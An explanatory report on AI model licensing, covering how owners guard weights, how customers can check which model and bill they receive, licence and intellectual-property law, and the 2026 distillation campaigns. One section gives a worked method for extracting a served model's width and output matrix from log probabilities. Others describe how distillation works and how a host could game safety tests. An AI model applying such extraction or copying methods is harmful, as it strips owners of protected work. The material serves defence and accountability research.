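# Licensing AI models: how owners protect the weights and how users check what they are served

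## How models are delivered and what each side can check

Companies that train large AI models usually license them rather than sell them. The customer pays to use the model on the owner's terms, and in most deals the owner keeps the weights, because anyone who had them could run the model without paying. Customers worry about whether they are being served the model they paid for and whether the seller's claims about it are true.

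Licensing a model involves up to four parties. The *owner* holds the rights in the model, the *host* runs it, the *user* pays for its outputs, and an *auditor* checks claims about it on behalf of others. One company is often both owner and host, but a user may also buy from a host that did not help make the model. How the model is delivered to the user largely determines what each party can check.

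### What a model consists of

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called its *weights*. During training, software repeatedly adjusts these numbers using examples, and afterwards they determine what the model produces from a given input. A model with 70 billion weights, or parameters, takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, a common precision, and fits on a portable drive. Anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model and alter it.

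*Inference* means running the finished model on an input. Language models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and hosts usually charge by the token. To write each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the host's software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Some hosts return the logarithms of a few of these probabilities, or *log probabilities*, along with the answer. They reveal far more about the model than the text does, since the text shows only which token was picked. The software usually picks partly at random, so the same model can give two different answers to the same question, and one odd answer is weak evidence about which model wrote it.

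*Quantization* stores the weights at lower numerical precision. At one byte per number, the 140-gigabyte file shrinks to 70 gigabytes, and the model is cheaper to run but behaves slightly differently. *Distillation* trains one model on the outputs of another, so a rival can capture part of a model's value without obtaining the file. A *hash* is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the weights. An owner can therefore publish a hash as a *commitment*, which ties the owner to one specific file without revealing it.

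### Three ways to deliver a model

An *API* (application programming interface) lets the user's software send text to the host's servers and get text back. The host holds the weights, and the user never receives them.

Access through an API became the usual way to sell the strongest models after 2020. OpenAI (2024) wrote in a comment to a US government agency that it released the full weights of GPT-2 after a staged trial that began in 2019, then offered the much stronger GPT-3 only through an API. When it launched that service in June 2020, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the revenue would pay for research, few customers could run such large models themselves, and an API let the company respond to misuse. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes how many other large developers that had once published their models also moved to closed services.

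A *protected copy* runs on the customer's device or premises, inside a system that the owner or its partner controls, so the customer can host the weights without being able to read them. According to Google's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer buys and maintains hardware that Google has certified, while Google supplies, deploys and manages the software. The Gemini models run inside confidential virtual machines, which the hardware shields from the rest of the computer, and the customer's programs reach them at an address on the local network. In December 2026, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced a similar arrangement for Anthropic's Claude models, which customers could run in their own data centres. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, reports that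 Amazon deploys and manages the system on the customer's site, and that developers call Claude through the same interfaces as in Amazon's cloud.

These products are sold mainly on privacy for the customer. Wheatley reports that all prompts and calculations stay within the customer's perimeter, out of reach of both Amazon and Anthropic. Keeping this data private does not help the customer verify which model the product runs.

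With *open weights*, anyone may download the file and run it. The user holds a full copy, though a licence may still restrict its use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta's Llama models, for example, come with restrictive conditions. Users who choose open weights also give up some capability. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models of early 2026 trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average.

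Many users of open-weight models rent access from a host rather than download the weights. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied this market with data from AI Ping, a service their own company runs. AI Ping listed 29 hosts in late 2025, and 24 of them offered at least one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A user who rents has only API access to whatever the host runs, but can compare its answers with those of the public weights.

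### What the host knows and the user sees

A host can see which file its servers loaded, what text they fed in, and every token the model produced. The user sees only the answer and a token count. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) compare this to what economists call moral hazard, where one party can act at another's expense because the other cannot observe what it does.

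Users can check less when they reach a model through an API gateway, a service that passes requests on to several hosts and sends one combined bill. They cannot observe which model the gateway selected, what settings it applied or how it computed the charge, according to *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026). The gateway's operator may also see only what the host returns.

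Some hosts return log probabilities, which give users a little more information to check. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, surveyed eleven API services in March 2025 and found that seven returned them, for anywhere from a single token to the top twenty candidates. The other four, Amazon's Bedrock, Nebius AI, Mistral and Anthropic, returned none.

A published hash identifies the file the owner means by a model's name, but the user still has to trust that the server loaded that file for their request.

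### Four claims a clinic may want checked

Suppose a clinic pays for a named 70-billion-parameter model to summarise letters about its patients, having chosen it partly for its high published score on a safety test. The clinic has four things to check.

The first is whether the host is running the named model at all. Cai and colleagues list what a host could run instead: a smaller model of the same family, a quantized version, a model from another family, or a version that someone has trained further. A host can save memory by running a smaller model. At two bytes per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes, while the model the clinic is paying for needs 140. A host may also switch models for an innocent reason, such as to send requests to a less busy machine that runs a different variant, but the clinic still gets the wrong model.

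Cai and colleagues turn this claim into a hypothesis that a user can test. Let P_spec(y | x) be the probability that the named model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y | x) the probability that the service gives it. If the host is honest, then for every prompt x that the clinic might send,

P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x).

The clinic can sample the service's answers as often as it is willing to pay for, but to check them, it needs answers from a copy of the model that it trusts. If the model is open-weight, the clinic can run a copy itself or ask someone else to. If it buys a closed model through a gateway, it can compare the gateway's answers with those from the owner's API. If it buys a closed model directly from the owner, it may have only the service's past answers to compare with, which show whether something changed but not whether it was the right model to begin with.

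The clinic also wants to know whether the model ran as promised, since even the right model can give poor results when the service around it is limited. For example, a gateway may cap input below the length the model can handle, so a summary of a long letter would leave out everything after the cutoff. Such differences are common between hosts that advertise the same model. Li and colleagues found that listed prices were often close to the official ones, but speed, input length and error handling varied enough to affect applications. They did not test whether each host ran the exact published weights, so their results describe the service but don't establish which model each host ran.

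The bill is also hard to check, because the same text can break into tokens in more than one way. In an example from Artola Velasco and colleagues, a model answers a question with "Tangier, Morocco" and produces the last word as one token. The host could report it as three, "Mor", "oc" and "co", and charge for two tokens that the model never generated. The text on the clinic's screen would be identical. The count is even harder to check for models that reason before they answer, because the major providers bill for the reasoning but show at most a summary of it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a call to OpenAI's o4-mini in which the host reported 2,624 reasoning tokens, which the user had no means of counting. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) describes how a host could inflate the bill even with an accurate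 count, by steering the named model into longer answers with many unnecessary tokens. The second and third claims overlap in this case, because the count is correct but the model did not run as promised.

The last claim is that the model has a stated property, here the safety score. The clinic can put the same test questions to the service if they are public. But Cai and colleagues warn that a host could recognise well-known test questions, send those to the genuine model and send ordinary requests to a cheaper one. Other properties are harder to check. If the owner says that it trained the model on no patient records, neither the model's answers nor its weights alone will show whether that is true.

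The table sets out how far the clinic gets by itself under each route.

| Claim | API | Protected copy on the clinic's premises | Open weights on the clinic's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The named model is running | **Alone:** statistical evidence, given a trusted copy to compare with. **With the host:** proof of which file the server loaded. | **Alone:** the same comparison. **With the owner:** a hardware-signed report of what the machine loaded. | **Alone:** hash the file and compare it with the owner's release. |
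| It ran as promised | **Alone:** speed, input limits and errors. **With the host:** hidden instructions and settings. | **Alone:** speed, input limits, and how much traffic leaves the building. **With the owner:** settings inside the sealed system. | **Alone:** the clinic chooses the settings itself. |
| The bill is right | **Alone:** a rough count of visible tokens. **With the host:** hidden reasoning, and the tokens the model really produced. | As for an API, if the owner charges by the token. A flat fee leaves nothing to count. | No host sends a token bill. The clinic pays for hardware and staff. |
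| The model has the stated property | **Alone:** repeat a public test on the service, which the host may recognise. **With the owner:** unpublished tests and training records. | As for an API. | **Alone:** repeat a public test on the exact weights. **With the owner:** unpublished tests and training records. |

With the protected copy, the machine stands in the clinic's own building, so the clinic controls its data and can measure or block what goes in and out. It still knows only about as much about the model itself as an API customer does, because it would have to open the model file to learn more, and the owner has sealed that file.

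### Why the owner does not simply show the weights

Publishing the weights would settle most of these questions, and some owners do. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one benefit of openness is that researchers outside the company can look for discrepancies between what a developer claims and how the model behaves.

An owner that depends on licence fees has too much to lose by releasing its weights openly. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished model takes a drive and some time, and the copy works as well as the original. Websites can remove a released model, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already saved the file can keep it and pass it on. Tse and colleagues observe that an owner can open a closed model later but can never close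 an open one. A cautious owner therefore has reason to wait even when it is undecided.

Owners also give a safety reason. Someone who holds the weights can train away a model's refusals, and the owner can no longer see or stop what that person does. OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had cut off state-backed hackers who were using its models, which would have been impossible if the hackers had run the models on their own machines. OpenAI had a commercial interest in this argument, and its 2020 launch post listed revenue first among its reasons. The argument holds regardless of motive, because an owner cannot switch off a copy it does not run.

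An owner could instead let a few trusted people inspect the weights, such as an auditor working under supervision, and the clinic could rely on their report. The clinic would then have to trust the auditor instead of the owner, and it still wouldn't know what the server runs after the inspection.

An API can reveal more than the owner intended even when it doesn't expose the weights. Some APIs used to let users make chosen tokens more or less likely. Researchers showed that they could use this feature repeatedly to reconstruct the full set of probabilities behind each answer, and several major providers then removed or restricted it, as Cai and colleagues recount. Those probabilities would have been some of the best evidence available to a clinic trying to work out which model it was using.

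## Licence terms and the law behind them

The clinic accepts the owner's terms before it sends any letters to a model. The terms determine which checks it may run, how it learns of changes and what it can claim if it is served the wrong model. They rest on copyright, trade-secret, patent and contract law, which protect a model less evenly than a licence's wording suggests.

### What API and on-premises customers agree to

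OpenAI's standard business agreement is dated 1 January 2026, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, still found it online in October. OpenAI also has a version for US government buyers, which the government's purchasing agency approved in April 2026. Anthropic's public terms date from June 2025, and ConductAtlas has recorded no change to them since it began tracking them. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for US government buyers ban competing products and reverse engineering in the same words that ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes from the public text. Gemini API customers accept Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) as well as its general API terms. Google has separate terms for customers who run its software on their own premises with no outside connection.

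| Terms | Reverse engineering | Training competing models | Publishing test results | Changes to the model | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, US government version | Banned, including model extraction | Banned, except for in-house classifiers and OpenAI's own fine-tuning service | Left to a separate publication policy | No material reduction without the buyer's consent | Security audit report once a year |
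| Anthropic, US government version | Banned, as is helping others do it | Banned | Not among the listed restrictions | Warranty that the service is meant to match its model card | Customer must answer reasonable questions about its use |
| Google, Gemini API additional terms | Banned, including extraction of weights | Banned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Google, on-premises terms | Banned, including prompts meant to reveal training data | Banned | Allowed on conditions | Customer must install each release within 30 days of notice | Verification clause covers the customer's security duties |

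The bans on reverse engineering could cover some of the clinic's checks. OpenAI defines the term to include any attempt to discover the "underlying components" of the service. A clinic that compares answers with those of a trusted copy to find out which model is running is arguably doing this. OpenAI seems unlikely to sue over a few hundred ordinary questions, but it could cite the clause when closing an account. Google's on-premises terms are a more direct obstacle, because they forbid the kind of prompts the clinic would probably need to learn whether patient records had gone into the training data. Google may cut off a customer on suspicion alone.

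Google's on-premises customers may publish benchmark results if they give enough detail for others to repeat the test. They must also let Google test their own public products and publish the results. This wouldn't matter to a clinic, but a software company might hesitate to agree. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* are stricter. Customers may test these products but may not show the output to third parties, except for a list of models on Google's agent platform. This restriction makes it hard to publish a convincing test, because the customer can't include examples.

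OpenAI's ordinary customers have weaker protection against changes than the government. OpenAI's public agreement of May 2025 promised notice only of an update that "materially reduces" what the service can do. The customer then had five business days to decide whether to leave, and ConductAtlas found the same deadline in the 2026 version. A host that switched to a quantized model and judged the loss small would have no duty under this clause to tell anyone. Model changes are also routine. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) describes an update to the Gemini API terms on 3 September 2026 that only replaced the name Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

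OpenAI has customers acknowledge that it charges for metered services "based on the usage calculated by OpenAI". Its yearly audit report covers the company's security controls, so customers can't use it to check their bills. Anthropic offers reports of the same kind. A clinic couldn't learn from any of these reports which model answered on a given day.

If a check finds the wrong model, the clinic can make a claim under the warranty. OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, and supplying a much weaker model under the same name would probably breach that. In its government terms, Anthropic warrants that its services "have been developed and are intended to operate" in line with the model card, the document describing a model's abilities and test results. A breach of this warranty would be harder to prove because it concerns intentions. Both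 companies limit most damages to the previous twelve months' fees. OpenAI lifts the limit for wilful misconduct, which should include deliberate substitution.

The clinic also has to check that the provider's terms allow it to use the service. Google bars customers from using the Gemini API in clinical practice. Its on-premises terms bar clinical purposes but allow administrative tasks, and summarising a patient's letter could count as either. OpenAI requires a signed healthcare addendum before customers send it protected health information.

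### What open-weight licences restrict

Users of open weights agree to far less. DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, a few paragraphs that let anyone use, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek added that users may distil R1 into other models. BigScience, an international research project, chose a "responsible AI" licence for its BLOOM model in 2022. The licence forbids uses such as giving medical advice and interpreting medical results, and users must pass these restrictions on to anyone who receives the model from them.

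Under Meta's 2025 licence for Llama 4, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2.5, the model in a 2026 dispute with the coding company Cursor, also has a size threshold, but companies that exceed it only have to display the model's name.

None of the licences for R1, BLOOM and Llama 4 bans reverse engineering or the publication of test results, and none gives either side a right to audit. All three allow users to train other models, on different conditions. Under the BLOOM licence, a model trained on BLOOM's outputs to perform similarly to BLOOM counts as a derivative and is subject to the same list of forbidden uses. Under the Llama 4 licence, anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs must start the model's name with "Llama".

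The owner also cannot silently change a copy that a user has downloaded. BigScience reserved a right to restrict misuse remotely and asked users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, but it has no technical means of enforcing either term on an offline machine.

### Copyright in weights and outputs

An open-weight licence assumes that the owner has a right which users need permission to exercise. Copyright is the obvious candidate, but whether it covers weights is unsettled.

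In the United States, copyright requires a human author and some creativity. People write the training program and choose the data, but the program sets each weight. Owners can argue that the choices made in training make the weights their work, or that the weights are part of a computer program, which copyright protects. Sceptics answer that weights are a functional by-product of those choices. The cost of training doesn't help the owner's case, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that effort alone doesn't make a work eligible for copyright.

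EU copyright law requires a work to be the author's "own intellectual creation", which leads to much the same argument. The EU also has a separate right that protects investment in databases, but its Court of Justice held in 2004 that this right covers investment in gathering existing data, not in creating new data. Training creates the weights, so the database right seems a poor fit.

If weights have no copyright, an open-weight licence is only a contract. Meta could enforce its terms against a company that accepted them, but perhaps not against one that got the weights from another website and never agreed to them. The lack of copyright matters less to owners of closed models, because they can still rely on secrecy.

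The law on outputs is clearer. A US appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026. Text that a model writes by itself therefore has no US copyright, though a person who rewrites or arranges it can own the copyright in what they added.

### Why trade-secret law rewards secrecy

Trade-secret law suits a closed model best, because protection doesn't depend on who the author was. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies if it has economic value because others don't know it and cannot readily find it out, and if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of the same year has nearly the same test. The weights of a leading model easily meet the value requirement, so the owner's case usually depends on whether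 the secrecy measures were reasonable.

An owner that publishes the weights loses the trade secret and any claim based on it against people who use them. Showing the weights to a visitor who has not promised confidentiality also puts that claim at risk. The Supreme Court stated in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that disclosing a trade secret to people with no duty of confidence ends the owner's property right. Even if the visitor tells nobody, a later defendant can cite the visit as evidence that the owner was careless.

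Disclosure under a confidentiality agreement has the opposite effect. The recipient has a duty to keep the information confidential, and the agreement is evidence that the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. In its strict on-premises terms, Google declares its models confidential information and requires the customer to limit access to named staff, keep access logs, restrict external drives, escort visitors and report any breach promptly. These rules make theft harder and would help Google in court if theft happened anyway.

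So an owner has good legal reason to refuse open inspection but little to refuse an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement. The owner's better objection is the practical one that if the auditor loses the file, the owner can sue for damages but a court can't make the weights secret again.

Unlike a patent, a trade secret protects only against theft and breach of confidence, not against someone who works out the secret by fair means. The 2016 US act states that reverse engineering and independent discovery are not improper. An owner that sells access to its model therefore needs a contract that forbids customers from reverse engineering the model.

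### What patents add

A patent stops others from using an invention, generally for 20 years from filing, even if they came up with it themselves. In return, the inventor has to publish how it works. Patents suit designs and training methods better than a particular set of weights, because the owner would have to disclose the weights to claim them. Google, for example, has a US patent on the attention-based network design behind most language models.

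US courts have also narrowed what companies can patent. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), an appeals court rejected patents on applying established machine-learning methods to a new kind of data. Even a valid patent on a training method is hard to enforce, because the patent holder cannot inspect a rival's servers to see how it trained a closed model, just as the clinic cannot inspect its host's servers.

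The Apache 2.0 licence, another common permissive choice, includes a patent licence from each contributor. The MIT licence doesn't mention patents, so a cautious company using open weights may prefer Apache.

### How far a contract can forbid reverse engineering

In the United States, reverse engineering is broadly lawful, but a customer can give up that freedom by contract. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), an appeals court allowed a company to copy a rival's program to study the parts that copyright doesn't protect. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), another appeals court enforced a licence that banned reverse engineering. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act also restricts breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, with a narrow exception for making programs work together.

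Under the EU Software Directive of 2009, anyone entitled to use a copy of a program may observe, study and test how it works while running it normally. They may also decompile it, which means turning the finished program back into readable code, where that is necessary to make another program work with it. Any contract term that removes these rights is void. The EU Trade Secrets Directive also allows people to take apart and test a product they lawfully hold, unless a valid contract forbids it.

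How much this helps the clinic depends on how it receives the model. If it uses an API, it holds no copy of the program, so its right to study one is doubtful. If it has a protected copy on its premises, it has a better claim to test the software by using it, but the directive gives it no right to read the protected weights just to see what they contain, and courts may not count weights as a "program". If the weights are open, the question rarely comes up.

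Some owners write their terms to allow for differences between countries' laws. OpenAI's definition of reverse engineering excludes anything the law does not let it forbid, and Anthropic's consumer terms have a similar exception. The same clause may therefore give a customer in Paris more freedom than one in Boston.

### Whether distillation is illegal

In February 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of distilling Claude through millions of queries. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, argues that such a company may not infringe copyright, because it collects answers without copying code or weights. The answers have no human author, so nobody holds copyright in them. The new model picks up a way of behaving from them, and copyright doesn't cover methods or functional processes. Karim cites *Lotus v. Borland*, a 1990s case in which a US court refused to protect the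 menu structure of a spreadsheet program.

The argument is strong for outputs, and the owners' own terms make it stronger. OpenAI assigns customers whatever rights it has in their outputs, so if it sued them for copying those outputs, it would be suing over rights it had already given them. Anthropic assigns its rights only if the customer complies with its terms, so a customer that distils Claude may never receive them. But if the outputs have no copyright, Anthropic has no copyright to withhold. The argument is weaker where a model repeats text that a person wrote, such as the owner's hidden instructions.

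Owners reply that they don't need copyright, because the customer broke a promise not to train a competing model. OpenAI has prepared for such a claim. Its agreement rules out compensation for lost profits in most disputes, but not when a customer breaches the restrictions on use.

A contract binds only those who agreed to it, so a laboratory that finds a collection of Claude's answers online has not broken any agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic's terms also forbid customers from helping others to compete, so it could pursue the customer who posted the answers, but it would first have to find that customer.

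The other weakness is specific to US law, where federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that serve the same purpose. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge dismissed contract claims over the copying of public posts, reasoning that X was trying to create its own copyright system. An earlier appeals decision, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), had let a seller restrict the use of uncopyrightable telephone listings by contract. A ban on building a rival product looks more like an ordinary commercial promise than a ban on copying does, which should help the owners, but a court could rule either way.

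Owners can also try trade-secret law. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that insurance quotes which anyone could look up one at a time might still form a secret database, and that collecting them in bulk with a bot could be improper. An owner could argue the same about millions of answers gathered through false accounts. The defendant would reply that studying a product's behaviour is what the law means by reverse engineering. Contract looks like the owner's best claim against a known customer, but all of these claims are doubtful against a stranger who merely obtained the answers.

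### Researchers and the case for a safe harbour

The same clauses also restrict people who test models in the public interest. OpenAI and Google both forbid customers to bypass safety measures, so a researcher who tries to get dangerous instructions out of a model to test its safeguards breaks the rule unless the company has given permission. The company is more likely to close the researcher's account than to sue, but losing the account can end a study.

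In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and report their findings responsibly. Companies could still suspend those researchers' accounts, so the paper also asked for protection against suspension, with independent bodies such as universities helping to decide who qualifies.

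Companies worry that attackers will call themselves researchers. The proposal partly addresses this by judging people by their conduct, since someone who reports a flaw privately and avoids harm is easier to tell apart from someone who sells it. The proposal is less convincing on live requests, because the company has to decide whether to block them before it knows what the person will do with the answers.

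Existing protections for researchers are incomplete. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. A study of bias or model substitution also may not count as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting research into AI trustworthiness from the rules on digital locks. It found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* lists one policy that defines good faith in reporting vulnerabilities and another on publication and research access. A company can withdraw such voluntary policies, whereas a statutory safe harbour would bind every owner.

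### Clauses a customer could ask for

Customers with bargaining power can try to negotiate changes to the standard terms. The US government has the right to refuse a material reduction in service under an addendum that adapts OpenAI's agreement to procurement law. A single clinic has little leverage and no such law to rely on, but a hospital group or a public purchasing body might get four additions to the terms.

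**A pinned-version clause** names one dated version of the model and states how long the host will serve it. It should also specify the numerical precision, or the host could quantize the model and serve it under the same name. Owners will want an exception for urgent security fixes. Google's on-premises terms require the customer to install each release within 30 days, so a customer who wants a pinned version would have to negotiate that duty away.

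**Notice of changes.** This term requires the host to tell the customer in advance about any change to the weights, precision or hidden instructions. It is best not limited to "material" changes, because the host would then decide which changes the customer hears about. With a month's notice, the clinic could run its own letters through both versions and compare the summaries.

A right-to-test clause lets the customer send test questions, compare the answers with those of other services, share them with an auditor and publish the results. The clause should state that none of this counts as reverse engineering and that the host won't suspend an account for it. The customer shouldn't have to announce its tests, because advance notice would help a dishonest host pass them.

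The owner can publish a hash of the weights file, which doesn't reveal the weights, and the contract can define the model by that hash. Serving any other file would then be a breach, so the clinic would not have to argue that a substitute was materially worse. It would still need evidence of which file the server had loaded, and would have to infer this from the model's answers unless the contract also required the host to provide that evidence.

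## Protecting a model offered through an API

Even when an owner keeps a model's weights on its own servers, customers who collect enough output can work out facts about the model's design or train their own model to behave like it. Owners have responded by returning less information and monitoring customers more closely. Both measures remove evidence that an honest user, such as the clinic, could have used to check the service.

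### What the raw scores give away

Before a language model assigns probabilities to the next token, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The earlier layers boil the text so far down to a list of d numbers, called the *hidden state* h, where d is the model's *width*. The model then multiplies h by a fixed matrix W, which has one row per token, to get the list of scores ℓ:

ℓ = W h.

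If a model has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each list ℓ contains 100,000 scores but is a weighted sum of only 4,096 columns of W. However many prompts a user tries, the score lists therefore stay within a 4,096-dimensional slice of a 100,000-dimensional space, much as dots on a flat sheet of paper stay within a two-dimensional plane in a three-dimensional room.

A user can find the width by collecting the score lists for 5,000 different prompts. Each of the first 4,096 lists will generally add a new direction. The other 904 add none, because each is a combination of the earlier ones. Rounding errors make these combinations slightly inexact, so in practice the user computes how far the data extend in each direction and looks for the point where the values drop almost to zero, which here comes after the 4,096th.

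APIs return log probabilities rather than raw scores, but the difference hardly matters. The log probability of token i is

log p_i = ℓ_i − log Σ_j exp(ℓ_j),

and the last term is the same for every token in the list. Subtracting one token's log probability from all the others removes it.

The user can also recover W from the same data, up to multiplication by an unknown 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. W has about 410 million entries in this example. A model of this width often has 7 or 8 billion weights, so the user would have learned about 5% of them, in scrambled form, and still couldn't run the model.

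Two teams showed in 2024 that this worked on commercial services. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only the top five tokens, but it let users raise the score of any token they chose. A user could push four new tokens into the top five alongside one reference token, read their values and subtract the increase. At four tokens per request, a full list of 100,000 takes 25,000 requests. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports extracting the final matrices of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20, and finding widths of 1,024 and 2,048. The team also worked out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but didn't publish it. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimates it at about 4,096.

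OpenAI then stopped the score adjustments from affecting the log probabilities it returned, and Google changed its API too. Some services, including Anthropic's, return no log probabilities.

A rival can use the width to guess how large a model is and what it costs to run, but not to reproduce what the model can do, so owners now worry much more about distillation.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

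To distil a model, a copier sends it many prompts, saves the answers and adjusts the weights of its own model, the *student*, until the student is likely to produce the same text. The copier can also have the original model grade the student's answers, then train the student on the grades. Both methods need only the text the original model returns. Owners routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but it remains unsettled whether distilling someone else's model is unlawful.

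In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Also in February, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

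Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, details attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says some of the details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Such a match would be good evidence, but only Anthropic has the records, so outsiders can't check it. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

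The numbers had grown by September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day. It attributes over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

The September report also describes two cases of model substitution. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same to customers who reached its models through certain coding tools. These customers may well have received better answers than they had paid for, so testing only for poor quality would not have revealed the substitution.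 But their data, which included passwords and internal documents, went to a company they hadn't chosen.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI took the companies' side in the same month. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It says the six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, likely with the Chinese government's awareness.

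The advisory gives little of the underlying evidence, and some of its details don't fit together. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, months before either of them. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3. The mismatch is a reason not to rely on the advisory for who copied which models, though it doesn't show that the campaigns didn't happen.

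### Why copying pays

A company that wants a capable model can skip much of the research by training it on answers from another company's model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody has published a distiller's accounts, but the size of the alleged Alibaba campaign allows a rough estimate. If each of its 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens of output, at the Claude Opus 4.6 list price of $25 per million tokens, the output would have cost about $7.5 million. Long prompts would add to that, while shared subscriptions and stolen payment cards would reduce it. The company would also still have to train the student model.

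DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 covers only the final training run, as the company's technical report said at the time, so it isn't comparable with the full cost of developing a model. The NSA, CISA and FBI also call the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

Blocking distillers also loses the owner revenue, because they pay for their usage unless they are using someone else's card. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic and described the lost revenue as meaningful. Anthropic conceded that the industry's incentives often favour doing nothing. Those incentives are probably even stronger for a cloud company that resells another firm's model, since it earns money on each token and loses little when somebody copies the model.

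Owners also argue that distillation is dangerous. According to Anthropic, the student model picks up the abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic also reports that in its experiments, a student can gain dangerous biological or hacking skills even from exchanges that barely touch on those subjects. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, but its first claim is hard to dispute, because whoever trains the student decides what it refuses.

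### Checking accounts and looking for patterns

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the accused companies reached it mostly through resellers that open accounts under false identities. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers, according to Anthropic. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, the network opened another. Anthropic therefore tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters used most. Honest researchers use these accounts too, and the checks also make it harder for a tester to open an account under a name the host won't recognise.

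Bans work better when the owner can identify a whole network of accounts at once. A single request for careful data analysis looks innocent, but Anthropic reports receiving variations of one such prompt tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, which also shared payment methods and timing. NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to share information with cloud platforms and API gateways. OpenAI has been closing thousands of linked accounts at a time, and tens of thousands in some weeks, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), which cites the company's November post.

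To find such patterns, the owner has to keep customers' requests long enough to compare them. Anthropic says on its privacy pages that it keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days because some misuse shows up only across many requests. It mentions espionage and extortion rather than distillation, but detecting distillation requires the same kind of record. The clinic's patient letters could therefore stay on the owner's servers for a month.

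A legitimate test can also look like an attempt to copy the model. Someone who wants to know which model an API serves may send one prompt hundreds of times, perhaps from several accounts so that the host can't single out the tester. A system built to catch repetitive, coordinated requests could easily flag these requests.

### Hiding the reasoning

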